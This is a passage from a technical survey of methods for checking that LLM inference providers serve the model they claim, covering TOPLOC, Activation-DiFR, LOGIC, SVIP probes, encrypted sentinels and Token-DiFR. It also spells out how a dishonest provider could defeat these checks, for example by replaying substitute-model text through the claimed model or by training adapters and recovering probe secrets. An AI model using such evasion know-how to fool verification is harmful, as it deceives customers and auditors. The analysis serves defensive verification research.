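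The estimate varies with the random choice of directions. The standard deviation of the estimated squared distance is about √(2/k) of its mean, which is 50% for k = 8 and 25% for k = 32. For large D, this percentage hardly depends on D, so a wider model doesn't need a longer fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues cite the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a more general result that a random projection can preserve all the distances among N points to within a small fraction ε if k is proportional to log N / ε².

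Suppose noise shifts each of 4,096 activations by 0.01 when the provider is honest, and substituting a cheaper model shifts each by 0.05. With k = 8, the typical distances are 0.028 and 0.14. An uncertainty of about 25% in each distance is small compared with the fivefold difference between them, and the verifier can reduce it further by averaging over several tokens.

Small activations have unreliable exponents, but this barely affects the distance. If rounding turns 0.03 into 0.04, for example, the exponent changes but the distance grows by at most 0.01. The verifier also gets a continuous score instead of a count of mismatches, and can set its tolerance using distances from honest runs.

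In the abstract of their conference paper, Karvonen and colleagues state that Activation-DiFR can detect misconfigurations with as few as two tokens. For 4-bit weights, the detailed results on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, give an AUC of 0.991 for one token, 0.9997 for two and 1.0000 for four. (Token-DiFR, their method that looks only at the generated tokens, needs about 300.)

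But these results call for caution, because runs that differed from the claimed configuration only in the sampling seed had an AUC of about 0.85, even though the seed doesn't affect how the model computes activations from a given text. The cause is probably the hardware, since the honest runs came from several GPU setups and the faulty ones all came from one. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a classifier can partly learn to recognise the setup instead of the fault. They also give a stricter score, which counts only cut-offs with fewer than 1% false alarms. On this score, the wrong seed is at 0.51, which is chance, as it should be. The 4-bit weights are at 0.67 for one token, 0.985 for two and 1.0000 for four, so four tokens is a safer figure than two.

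Karvonen and colleagues also worked out how many bytes each method needs. As a test they chose a subtler change, the compression of the KV cache to 8 bits, and measured the smallest fingerprint that reached a given AUC under the 1% limit on false alarms. With the same type of GPU on both sides, the results in bytes per token were:

| Target AUC | Llama-3.1-8B, Activation-DiFR | Llama-3.1-8B, TOPLOC | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR | Qwen3-30B-A3B, TOPLOC |
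|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.125 | 0.219 | 0.156 | 0.312 |
| 0.99 | 0.219 | 0.406 | 0.219 | 0.438 |
| 0.999 | 0.312 | 0.625 | 0.281 | 0.562 |
| 0.9999 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

Activation-DiFR needs roughly half as much. These figures count one byte per transmitted number and allow fingerprints on only some of the tokens, so the TOPLOC columns describe a much slimmer version than the standard one with its 8 bytes per token. On matched hardware the saving is of little practical importance. For an answer of 1,000 tokens it is the difference between 375 and 750 bytes, when the text itself takes up several thousand. (With different GPUs on the two sides, both methods need far more.)

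### LOGIC: probabilities instead of activations

Both schemes require the provider to modify its serving software to access the activations. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) avoids this by using log probabilities, which common serving programs can already return. The method comes from Inference.net, whose network has had up to 10,000 GPUs belonging to outside operators, from data centres to laptops. Anyone can join, so the company has good reason to check what the operators run.

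For every generated token, the provider records the most likely candidates, usually 20, with their log probabilities. It rounds the log probabilities to the nearest 0.001 and compresses the record to 25 to 31 bytes per token, three or four times as much as TOPLOC uses. The verifier picks random positions in the answer, ten by default, and recomputes the candidates there. At each position, it keeps only the candidates that appear on both lists. It then pools the log probabilities from all positions, keeping the provider's separate from its own.

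A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the two pools. For every value x, it computes the share of numbers in each pool that are at most x, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. It converts this gap into a p-value, which is close to 1 if the pools are nearly identical. LOGIC accepts the provider if p is at least 0.95.

This cut-off is unusual for a p-value, which normally gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large between two independent samples from the same source. With independent samples, p would fall below 0.95 in about 95% of honest cases. The cut-off works for LOGIC because its samples aren't independent. An honest provider and the verifier calculate the same numbers from the same text, and these differ only by noise, so p is almost exactly 1. Here p works as a similarity score, but it doesn't give the rate of false alarms, which the verifier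 has to find by experiment.

Singh's experiment used 10,000 prompts and Llama-3.2-3B. Honest operators with an H100 or an RTX 4090 scored above 0.999. Operators who ran the 1B model from the same family scored about 0.006, and those who ran an 8-bit version scored about 0.15. The cut-off therefore separated all honest operators from dishonest ones.

The verifier does more work than the ten single-token passes Singh describes. To recompute the candidates at position 800, the reference model needs a KV cache for the 799 tokens before it, so the verifier must process nearly the whole text. One replay of the text would give the verifier the probabilities at every position for about the same amount of compute. In Singh's measurements, checking ten positions took 0.98 seconds.

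LOGIC's main claim is that it resists cheating during decoding, where a provider processes the prompt with the claimed model and then switches to a cheaper one to generate the answer. Singh argues that TOPLOC can't detect this because it validates only the prompt, whereas LOGIC samples positions in the answer. This is wrong, because TOPLOC validates the answer too. As the library's example shows, the provider makes a fingerprint for the prompt and for every group of generated tokens. If it sends the cheaper model's activations for the answer, TOPLOC compares them with the claimed model's, just as LOGIC would.

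The claim about LOGIC assumes, as Singh's analysis does, that a provider generating with the cheaper model also reports that model's log probabilities. These differ from the verifier's, so the test detects the switch. But log probabilities, like activations, depend only on the weights and the text, so anyone who has the claimed model can compute the correct ones even for text that another model wrote. If a provider reports those, the verifier is comparing the claimed model with itself, and p will be close to 1. LOGIC therefore catches a provider that carelessly reports the cheaper model's log probabilities after decoding with it, but it is no stronger than TOPLOC against one that deliberately reports the claimed model's.

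### The right model read the text, but did it write it?

Comparing a model's internal numbers after a replay cannot show what produced the text. Prime Intellect, which developed TOPLOC, acknowledges in *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) that the original scheme could verify the computation up to the last hidden state but could not detect changes in sampling or the use of arbitrary token sequences as input.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider can't produce valid fingerprints for a degraded model's text without using the same computation and memory it wanted to save, because it still has to run the correct model over that text. The forward pass is by far the largest part of the cost of inference, and therefore the main reason to cheat.

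The argument is right about the amount of arithmetic, but it leaves out that the provider only has to replay the text, as the verifier does. Replay makes fingerprints easy to check and also easy to produce for someone else's text. Jaghouar and colleagues put the advantage of replay over generation at up to 100 times, far above the three to five times that Karvonen and colleagues give.

Wang and colleagues put the computation needed for a replay at about 1% of that needed for inference. Their formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and answer, which doesn't measure computation. It gives 1% for a prompt of 10 tokens and an answer of 990, but a replay has to process all 1,000 tokens.

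Solberg's measurements on Qwen2.5-32B allow a better estimate. On a busy server handling 32 requests at once, the model generated 270 tokens a second and its 8-bit version generated 542. Prefill, the processing of input tokens, ran at about 5,700 tokens a second. For a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token answer, the correct model needs 2.62 seconds of GPU time: 0.72 for the prompt and 1.90 for the answer. The 8-bit version would need 1.66 seconds if it read the prompt at the same speed. Replaying the prompt and answer through the correct model adds 0.81 seconds, which raises the total to 2.47 and removes most of the saving.

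The table also shows the calculation for a short prompt with a long answer, and for a substitute model that takes a sixth as much compute to run. That is roughly the size ratio of Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.1-405B.

| Request | Substitute | Saving if nobody checks | Saving after paying for a replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096-token prompt, 512-token answer | 8-bit version | 36% | 5% |
| 4,096-token prompt, 512-token answer | Model at a sixth of the cost | 83% | 52% |
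| 100-token prompt, 2,000-token answer | 8-bit version | 50% | 45% |
| 100-token prompt, 2,000-token answer | Model at a sixth of the cost | 83% | 78% |

These figures are rough, since they assume that the speeds stay the same for all lengths. But they show that a fingerprint removes nearly all of the incentive to cheat when the prompt is long and the substitution saves only a little. It removes very little of that incentive when the answer is long, as is typical of models that reason at length before they reply.

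The memory requirement is the stronger part of the argument. The correct model has to be loaded into a GPU's memory before it can replay anything. An operator with a single consumer card may have chosen a smaller model because the claimed one doesn't fit, and in that case can't produce valid fingerprints. But a large provider could spread the cost of one machine with the correct model over many that run the cheaper one.

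An honest provider can also get part of the saving through speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model rejects some tokens by a rule that keeps the probabilities of the final text exactly as they would have been without the draft. Karvonen and colleagues give typical speedups of two to three times. A provider that has the small model write the text and the large model only read it leaves out the rejection step. Its gain over honest speculative decoding is smaller than the table's comparison with plain generation suggests.

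### The extra checks in INTELLECT-2

This gap mattered in the INTELLECT-2 run of 2025, when the company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train a model with 32 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Volunteers' machines acted as the providers by generating the attempts, and trusted machines acted as verifiers. Text from a weaker model could have spoiled the training, even if it came with valid fingerprints. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore combined TOPLOC with checks on the text itself.

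One check uses the probabilities that the verifier already gets from its replay. If the claimed model wrote the text, it will have given most of the chosen tokens a high probability. Very unlikely tokens will be rare, since a token with a probability of 0.1% should be chosen only about once in every thousand opportunities. A smaller model assigns different probabilities, so it more often picks tokens to which the larger model gives a probability near 0. Jaghouar and colleagues describe the distribution of the chosen tokens' probabilities as having a single peak near 1 when the claimed model wrote the text, and a second peak near 0 when a smaller model wrote it and the larger one only processed it.

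This addresses the gap because it tests whether the text looks like something the claimed model would have written. How well it works depends on how different the substitute is. A much smaller model should produce a clear second peak, but an 8-bit version of the same model hardly would, because it assigns almost the same probabilities to tokens. Karvonen and colleagues often found that over 95% of tokens were identical even when the provider's configuration had a minor fault. So the check is strongest against the substitutes that save the provider the most money, and a model very similar to the claimed one can still write text that looks entirely normal.

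Another check is meant to stop providers from cutting answers short to save money. The verifier accepts an answer only if it reaches the maximum length or ends with the token that marks the end of a text, and in the second case the model must have given that token a probability above 0.1. This threshold is a compromise. The check rejects some answers from honest providers, because a model will sometimes produce the end token when its probability is only 0.05. It can also accept an answer that a provider cut short where the end token had a probability of 0.15, even though the model would have continued from there 85% of the time.

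The providers also couldn't choose their problems, since they might have picked easy ones or ones they had already solved. Each machine had to calculate a seed from its address, the current training step and the number of answers it had submitted for that step. The seed determined which problems the machine received, and the verifier could repeat the calculation.

In June 2025, Prime Intellect announced a second version of TOPLOC for a project in which each machine holds only some of a model's layers and passes its activations on to the next. If the final fingerprint is correct, the verifier accepts the work of every machine in the chain. If not, the verifier replays the chain stage by stage until it finds the first machine whose activations are wrong, and that machine loses its reward. The new version also replaces the indirect test on token probabilities. It makes the random numbers used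 to draw each token reproducible, so the verifier can estimate which token the claimed model would have drawn.

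## How does a secret probe on hidden representations work?

Checking a fingerprint requires a replay through a reference model, which most customers can't run. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) aims to spare them the replay. (The lead author is not the Sun who worked on zkLLM.) A platform that connects customers with providers runs the claimed model in advance and uses its activations to train a few small networks. The customer needs only these networks, which use 1.4 gigabytes of GPU memory and took about 0.006 seconds to check a prompt.

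Sun and colleagues ask for activations because the text of an answer reveals too little about which model wrote it. They trained a classifier on answers to 90,000 prompts to tell Llama-2-13B from six smaller models. It raised false alarms in 36.1% of cases and missed 58.9% of the smaller models' answers.

### A label that anyone can compute

SVIP uses the activations of the last layer, which Sun and colleagues call hidden representations. The provider runs the model on a prompt x and gets one row of activations per token, written h(x). It feeds these rows into a small network g, the feature extractor, which compresses them into a vector z of 1,024 numbers. The provider returns z, which is about 4 kilobytes, with its answer.

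The customer computes a label y(x) from the prompt x alone. The label could record, for example, which words from a fixed list occur in the prompt. If the list is a, b, c, d, the prompt "abcc" has the label (1, 1, 1, 0). The customer also uses a second small network f to predict this label from z, and accepts if the prediction f(z) matches y(x).

A match is evidence that the provider ran the claimed model because the platform trained g and f only on that model's activations. Another model encodes the same prompt differently, so g and f should fail to recover the label from its activations. The label also lets the platform check that the vector came from this prompt. A plain classifier would check only whether the activations came from the claimed model, so a provider could return stored activations from an unrelated prompt.

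But this simple version fails against a provider that cheats on purpose. The label is public, so the provider can compute it and search for a vector that f maps to it, without running any language model. A correct label therefore proves only that the provider has seen the prompt. When Sun and colleagues tried this attack against a probe for Llama-2-13B, forged vectors passed for 99.90% of 10,000 prompts.

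### Making the label depend on a secret

The full protocol adds a secret s, a string of 48 bits, which the platform gives to the customer and withholds from the provider. A check then has four steps:

1. The platform sends the provider t(s), a row of numbers that a private network computes from the secret. It is as long as the activations for one token.
2. The provider runs the claimed model on the prompt, joins t(s) to the activations as an additional row, and returns z = g(t(s), h(x)).
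3. The customer computes the label y(x, s), now a vector of 128 numbers that depends on both the prompt and the secret, and the prediction f(z).
4. The customer accepts if the distance between them is small enough: ‖f(z) − y(x, s)‖ ≤ η.

Without s, the provider can't compute the label directly. An honest provider can still return a vector that leads to the right label, because the platform trained g and f together to produce that label from t(s) and the claimed model's activations.

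This works only if different secrets give clearly different labels, so the platform trains the labelling network to make the labels differ. For the same prompt, two random secrets gave labels further apart than η in 99.47 to 99.87% of cases, depending on the claimed model. A provider that guessed a secret would pass about once in 200 attempts at best.

The prediction never equals the label exactly, even when the provider is honest. The platform measures the distance between the two for many honest runs and sets the tolerance η at the 95th percentile, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 5% per prompt. Most of this tolerance is needed because the small networks recover the label only approximately, not because of rounding.

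### How often it was right

Sun and colleagues trained probes for five claimed models with 13 to 70 billion parameters and tested each against six substitutes with 1.5 to 7 billion. They paired each of 10,000 chat prompts with 30 random secrets. They call a false alarm a "false negative" and a miss a "false positive". The last two columns of this table show false alarms on two collections of prompts that differed from the training data: ToxicChat (toxic messages) and WebQuestions (short factual questions).

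| Claimed model | False alarms | Misses, six substitutes | Misses, random numbers | False alarms, ToxicChat | False alarms, WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 4.41% | 1.75–2.44% | 1.97% | 3.40% | 6.80% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 3.47% | 0% | 0% | 15.35% | 5.72% |
| OPT-30B | 3.42% | 0.33–0.83% | 0.05% | 2.56% | 6.37% |
| Falcon-40B | 3.02% | 0–0.01% | 0% | 10.30% | 15.98% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.13% | 0.81–2.07% | 0.26% | 9.24% | 13.18% |

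The low miss rates show only that the probe rejects scrambled input, which is much easier than rejecting a close relative of the claimed model. All six substitutes have fewer activations per token than any of the claimed models, so Sun and colleagues multiplied the substitutes' activations by a random matrix to bring them to the right length. The probe therefore never received those activations in their original form. For Llama-2-13B, the substitutes passed about as often as random numbers did.

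The false-alarm rate depends heavily on what customers ask. For Falcon-40B it rose from 3% to 16% on the factual questions, which Sun and colleagues call a slight increase. Training a probe on the kind of prompt it will see helps. Probes trained and tested on mathematics or programming problems had false-alarm rates of 1 to 2.3%. A platform would need training data that resembles its customers' prompts, and would have to notice when those prompts change.

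### Combining thirty prompts

A false-alarm rate of 3% is too high to justify accusing a provider, so Sun and colleagues combine the results of many prompts. In their example, the provider claims to run Llama-3.1-70B, the substitute is Llama-2-7B, and the customer accepts the provider if at least half of 30 prompts pass. An honest provider is rejected only if 16 or more prompts fail, and each prompt has a 3.13% chance of failing. Sun and colleagues give the probability of rejecting an honest provider as 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁹.

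That figure comes from approximating the number of failures by a bell curve, which is badly wrong so far from the mean. The exact calculation is

Σ (k = 16 to 30) C(30, k) × 0.0313ᵏ × 0.9687³⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁷

This is more than 10³² times as large, though still negligible. A theorem in the paper's appendix guarantees only that the chance is below about two in a million.

All three numbers assume that the 30 results are independent, and that assumption matters far more than the choice of formula. One customer's prompts tend to be similar, use the same secret, and often run on the same hardware. Suppose 1% of customers ask the kind of question on which an honest provider fails the check 60% of the time. This adds only 0.6 percentage points to the average false-alarm rate per prompt, but these customers would wrongly reject an honest provider more than 80% of the time. The overall rate of false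 accusations would be about 0.8%, and would rise towards 1% as the same customers sent more prompts. The differences between the prompt collections in the table suggest that something like this could happen.

Sun and colleagues also consider a provider that substitutes only some of the time. They propose an algorithm that uses the results to estimate how often the provider switched and each model's pass rate. A list of passes and failures can't determine all three values, because many combinations give the same overall pass rate. The verifier can still estimate the share of switched requests if it takes the two pass rates from earlier tests. With the rates in the example, an overall pass rate of 68% would mean that the provider had switched on about 30% of requests.

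### How long a secret lasts

The protocol's security depends on replacing the secrets before a provider learns enough to defeat them. Sun and colleagues tested two ways a provider might learn this.

In the first, the provider trains an extra network, called an adapter, to convert a cheap substitute model's activations into ones that the probe accepts. Each adapter works for only one secret and improves with more training prompts. The adapter's success rate stayed below 50% with up to 400 prompts for Llama-2-13B, and with up to 600 or 800 for Llama-3.1-70B, depending on the substitute. The platform should therefore change the secret after 400 to 600 prompts. Because this rule counts customers' prompts, it doesn't firmly limit a provider's training data when the claimed model is public. It mainly limits how long an adapter remains useful.

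The second possibility is that the provider poses as a customer. As a customer it receives secrets, and as a provider it receives the matching rows t(s), so it can collect pairs and train a network to work backwards from t(s) to s. Knowing the secret, it could compute the labels, and the protocol would be no stronger than the simple version. Across the five claimed models, the share of new secrets that such a network recovered was:

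| Pairs collected | Secrets recovered |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% |
| 50,000 | 0–2.7% |
| 100,000 | 1.2–6.4% |
| 200,000 | 12.4–40.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.9–92.3% |

Sun and colleagues suggest limiting how quickly anyone can obtain new secrets, and retraining the whole protocol after 200,000 secrets. At 400 to 600 prompts per secret, that many would cover 80 to 120 million prompts.

In both tests they count the protocol as holding if the attack succeeds less than half the time, which is a generous standard. A provider whose vectors pass half the time would pass the 30-prompt test, which requires at least 15 passes, in 57% of cases. If the customer required 24 passes instead, that provider would pass the test 0.07% of the time, and an honest one would fail about three times in 100,000, again assuming independence. The limit on secrets could also be stricter. Retraining takes less than an hour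 and a half on one GPU, and 50,000 secrets would still cover 20 to 30 million prompts.

### Why the platform has to be trusted

Ong and colleagues, who developed TOPLOC, object that SVIP needs a trusted platform and that a provider can pose as a customer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) repeats both objections and adds that the platform has to train new networks for every model it offers.

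The limits on secrets answer the second objection, but they are only as good as the attacks used to set them. Sun and colleagues reply to the first objection that a platform has a commercial interest in catching cheats, since customers who can't rely on its providers will leave. Two of them work at Hyperbolic, a company that runs such a platform. Their argument is reasonable where a platform rents out the hardware of many small operators and a single cheat harms its reputation. But this commercial interest doesn't protect the customer if the platform itself profits from cheaper service or passes secrets to a favoured provider.

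### What the probe leaves untested

None of the substitutes was a quantized version of the claimed model, which is the hardest substitution to notice. The activations do contain the information needed to detect it. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) trained a simple linear classifier to tell the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model apart. This was impossible from the generated text, but from the activations the classifier was almost always right, starting at the first quantized layer. SVIP's networks, by contrast, are trained only to recover a label from the claimed model's activations, and are not penalised for also recovering it from an 8-bit copy. They may do so easily, since an 8-bit copy encodes the prompt in almost the same way.

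Sun and colleagues also don't report testing a provider whose hardware differs from that used for training, so their false-alarm rates may leave out some of the variation that honest providers produce. Wang and colleagues compared the activations of Qwen2.5-7B on an Apple M4 processor and an Nvidia RTX 5090, then replaced the model on the Nvidia card with a quantized version, which caused much larger deviations. SVIP's networks would have to tolerate the hardware differences but still detect the quantized model.

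The most serious gap is that h(x) contains only the activations for the prompt. A pass is therefore evidence that the claimed model processed the prompt, but not that it wrote the answer. In the experiments, the prompts were also cut or padded to 48 tokens, which a large model can process in roughly the time it takes to generate one token. A TOPLOC fingerprint at least requires the claimed model to process the whole answer. Sun and colleagues mention in an appendix that future versions could include activations for the answer, which they expect to add security "under certain threat models".

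*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) simulated a provider that uses the claimed model for the check and a substitute for the customer's answer. All 11 substitutes passed an SVIP-style check. This follows from the set-up, because the verifier was looking at the claimed model's own activations. Liu describes SVIP as sending its probes after the answer, whereas in the original design the vector comes with the answer, but a provider could use different models for the check and the answer in either case.

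Liu's remedy is to have the provider publish a hash that commits it to a summary of its activations for the served text before the verifier picks the positions to inspect. The provider could still generate the text with a substitute model and then run the claimed model over it to get these activations. Liu found that this took 97% as much compute as honest service, but tested only one serving setup. The figure may be far lower for long answers, because a model can process existing text much faster than it can generate new text.

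### Hiding the check inside an encrypted prompt

SVIP's gap exists because the provider can treat the check and the answer separately. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by making the two indistinguishable to the provider. The method starts from private inference, in which a provider runs a model on a prompt it can't read. One way to do this is to compute directly on encrypted data. Another, secure multi-party computation, splits the data between several machines so that none can reconstruct it alone.

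Before encrypting the prompt, the customer inserts three extra tokens, called sentinels, at random positions. The customer also changes the attention mask, which determines which tokens can use information from which others, so that the sentinels and the real prompt don't affect each other. The provider returns encrypted logits for every position. The customer decrypts them and compares those at the sentinels with the correct values, which a trusted party has computed once for each model and published. In a prompt of 100 tokens there are about 177,000 ways to place three sentinels, so the provider is very unlikely to guess their positions.

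The method uses new sentinels in every pass through the model, including each pass that generates a token of the answer. The customer can choose the next token from the returned logits or, at temperature 0, check that the provider chose the token with the highest logit. Unlike SVIP, the method therefore covers the generation of the answer.

Pal and colleagues also tested the subtle changes that SVIP's tests left out. They summed the absolute differences between all the logits at the three sentinels. The table gives the largest total for honest runs and the smallest for each substitution.

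| Change | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| None, except for batch size | 4 | 11 |
| One step of fine-tuning | 471 | 1,090 |
| 8-bit version | 3,499 | 8,746 |
| Another model of the same family | 329,096 | 643,719 |

They recommend a tolerance of 15 to 20, which separates these cases perfectly but is probably far too strict in practice. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so each total covers about 385,000 logits. A tolerance of 20 therefore lets each logit differ by only 0.00005 on average. Cooper and colleagues found that moving to another type of GPU shifted the gap between the top two logits by a median of 0.063 in bf16. If every logit moved by half that amount, an honest provider's total would be about 12,000, well above the smallest total for the 8-bit version. Private inference also often approximates some of the model's functions, which would add to an honest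 provider's differences.

A second weakness is that the check covers only the sentinels, so a provider can skip part of the encrypted input and still pass if that part happens to contain none. Pal and colleagues therefore advise against using sentinels alone with multi-party computation, where the separate positions remain visible. Their second protocol uses an idea similar to SVIP's to protect the real prompt as well. The customer adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to the prompt's tokens, and a small network must identify the pattern from the returned activations.

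This network is right about 99% of the time, but the rule requires it to be right at every position. If its errors were independent, an honest provider would fail on 1 − 0.99¹²⁸ = 72% of 128-token prompts. The errors are probably correlated, because the experiments gave all tokens in a prompt the same pattern, and that would make the true failure rate lower. Pal and colleagues don't report that rate.

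The word "cheap" in the paper's title refers to the overhead of adding verification to private inference, which is itself slow. With two-party computation, Llama-2-7B took 22 seconds to generate one token and 38 minutes to generate 100. This was about 16 times as fast as zkLLM, but it is practical only for customers who would pay for the privacy anyway. The check also fails if the two parties collude. Trusted hardware can provide the privacy with an overhead of only 5 to 10%, but the customer then has to trust the chip to hide the sentinels' positions from the provider.

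## Can the generated tokens themselves serve as evidence?

Token-DiFR (Token-Divergence-From-Reference), the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, needs only the answer's tokens. The provider draws its random numbers from a seed that the verifier knows, so the verifier can replay the answer with the claimed model and work out which token it should have picked at each position. Fingerprints and probes both require the provider to send something besides the answer, and neither shows that the claimed model wrote the text.

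### How a seed settles the choice of token

The method relies on Gumbel-Max sampling, in which the software adds random noise to each token's logit and picks the token i with the largest sum, ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ.

To see why this gives every token the right probability, suppose the software starts with a random waiting time Eᵢ for each token. These times follow the exponential distribution, like the time until a radioactive atom decays. A Gumbel number is minus the logarithm of such a time, gᵢ = −ln Eᵢ. With wᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/T), this gives

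ℓᵢ/T + gᵢ = ln wᵢ − ln Eᵢ = −ln(Eᵢ / wᵢ)

The token with the smallest Eᵢ/wᵢ therefore has the largest sum. Token i has the smallest ratio with probability wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ, which is exactly the probability the model assigns to it. vLLM uses this exponential form directly, drawing the exponential numbers from a separate random generator for each request.

The software doesn't have to compute the probabilities because it needs only the position of the largest sum, as *FlashSampling* (2026) explains. The trick also works on part of the vocabulary, according to *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021), so the software can drop the tokens that top-k and top-p exclude and compare the sums for the rest.

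Once the seed has fixed the numbers gᵢ, the choice depends only on the logits, and an honest provider's logits differ from the verifier's only by rounding. The Token-DiFR score measures how far the claimed token c was from winning, using the verifier's logits and the shared noise:

score = maxᵢ (ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c)

The score is 0 if the provider returned the verifier's best token. The example uses a vocabulary of three tokens and a temperature of 1. Each cell in the last three columns gives the logit, then the logit plus the noise.

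| Token | Shared noise | Verifier | Honest provider | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.30 | 2.00 → 2.30 | 1.97 → 2.27 | 0.50 → 0.80 |
| blue | 0.75 | 1.50 → 2.25 | 1.54 → 2.29 | 1.00 → 1.75 |
| green | −0.40 | 0.00 → −0.40 | 0.01 → −0.39 | 3.00 → 2.60 |

The verifier expects "red", but rounding makes the honest provider return "blue", which scores 2.30 − 2.25 = 0.05. The wrong model returns "green", which scores 2.30 − (−0.40) = 2.70. The claimed model picks "green" about one time in 13, so the token would look unremarkable to a verifier who didn't know the seed. But given the seed, an honest provider could return it only if rounding had changed the gap between two logits by 2.7.

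In general, if rounding shifts no logit by more than δ, an honest provider's score can't exceed 2δ. This is because, in the provider's computation, the chosen token's sum was at least as large as that of the token the verifier would have chosen, and each token's logit differs from the verifier's value for it by at most δ. In the example δ is 0.04, so the limit is 0.08. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* describes software that reproduces inference bit for bit across several types of Nvidia GPU, which would reduce δ to zero.

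The filters are an exception to this limit. Rounding can move a token into or out of the set that top-p keeps. If the provider returns a token that the verifier's filter excludes, the score is infinite. If the provider's filter excluded the verifier's top choice, the score is finite but may be large. In honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B on an H200 GPU, 0.04% of scores were infinite. Of the finite scores, 99.9% were below about 0.12, but one in 10,000 was above 1.9, probably because of the filters.

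### From single tokens to a verdict

A single token is weak evidence because most tokens are easy to predict. When Karvonen and colleagues gave the provider the wrong seed, its tokens still matched the verifier's 76% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 85% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. With the right seed but 4-bit weights, 92 to 93% matched, compared with 95 to 100% in honest runs. A matching token scores 0 whatever model the provider ran, so the verifier has to average over many tokens.

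Before averaging, the verifier clips the scores, replacing any score above a limit with the limit. Otherwise a single infinite score would make the average infinite. The limit comes from trusted runs and might be the value that 99.9% of honest scores stay below. This limit works well for detecting quantization, which causes many modest deviations, because it keeps a few extreme scores from dominating the average. A rare bug produces only a few extreme scores, so a higher limit, at 99.999%, is better for detecting it. In some cases a good choice of limit cut the number of tokens needed by a factor of more than five.

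Trusted runs also give the tolerance, which could be the average score that only 1% of honest batches of the same size exceed. As a shortcut, Karvonen and colleagues also suggest running one reference setup with a small deliberate change, such as an 8-bit KV cache, and treating any score worse than that setup's as a fault. The trusted runs need to use the same precision as the advertised service, because *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* found that Token-DiFR otherwise flags honest 4-bit services.

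To test the method, Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts from UltraChat, with answers of up to 512 tokens. They report about a million tokens per configuration, though their detailed counts range from about 380,000 to 810,000. The claimed configuration used bf16, temperature 1.0, top-k 50 and top-p 0.95. Each faulty configuration made one change, using 4-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache, a temperature of 1.1 or a different seed. They also simulated a sampling bug that picked 1% of tokens at random from the top two or top 32 candidates, ignoring the logits.

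When both sides used the same type and number of GPUs and the same software, Token-DiFR reliably detected even the smallest faults within a few thousand tokens. For the two dense models, detecting 4-bit weights or a wrong seed took 100 to 500 tokens, and detecting an 8-bit cache usually took 1,000 to 5,000.

The detailed figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B seem to come from a harder test in which the honest runs used several GPU setups. The table gives the stricter AUC, which counts only cut-offs with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

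| Tokens in batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

Karvonen and colleagues state in their abstract that the method detects 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. That is the ordinary AUC, but on the stricter score 1,000 tokens is a safer figure. Each batch consisted of tokens picked at random from all the answers. Neighbouring tokens share a context, so 300 tokens from one answer probably provide less evidence than 300 picked at random.

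The wrong temperature is hard to find because it can only produce small scores. At temperature 1.1 the provider picks the token with the largest ℓᵢ + 1.1gᵢ, while the verifier looks for the largest ℓᵢ + gᵢ. If b is the verifier's favourite and c the provider's token, it follows that

score ≤ 0.1 × (g_c − g_b)

Gumbel numbers rarely differ by more than a few units, so the score is at most a few tenths. In the experiments, 99.9% of the finite scores were below about 0.3 for all three models. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, moving an honest provider to an A100 produced scores above that level at 1% of positions, which made the fault undetectable from the scores. The fault is easier to detect from the filters. A higher temperature spreads the probability over more tokens, so top-p lets through some that the verifier excludes. For Llama-3.1-8B, this happened at 0.85% of positions, about 20 times the rate for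 an honest provider.

Sampling bugs are also easier to find when the bad picks fall outside the verifier's filter. Over 90% did when the bug picked among 32 candidates, but when it picked between two, most bad picks were plausible tokens. In the mixed-hardware test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two-candidate bug could not be detected from the average score. Karvonen and colleagues detected it by setting every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero before averaging, which gave an AUC of 1.0 with 10,000 tokens, about 100 of them faulty picks.

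### Cross-entropy, which needs no seed

A verifier that doesn't know the seed can still measure how unlikely the answer is under the claimed model. The cross-entropy of a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the reference model gives it. In the three-token example, "blue" has a cross-entropy of 1.05 and "green" 2.55. If another model wrote the text, the average cross-entropy should usually be higher than if the claimed model had written it.

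This signal is weaker than the seeded score because honest tokens vary so much. On Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights raised the average cross-entropy from 0.50 to 0.56, while the standard deviation for single tokens was 0.98. The same fault raised the average Token-DiFR score from almost 0 to 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The number of tokens a test needs grows with the square of the standard deviation divided by the shift:

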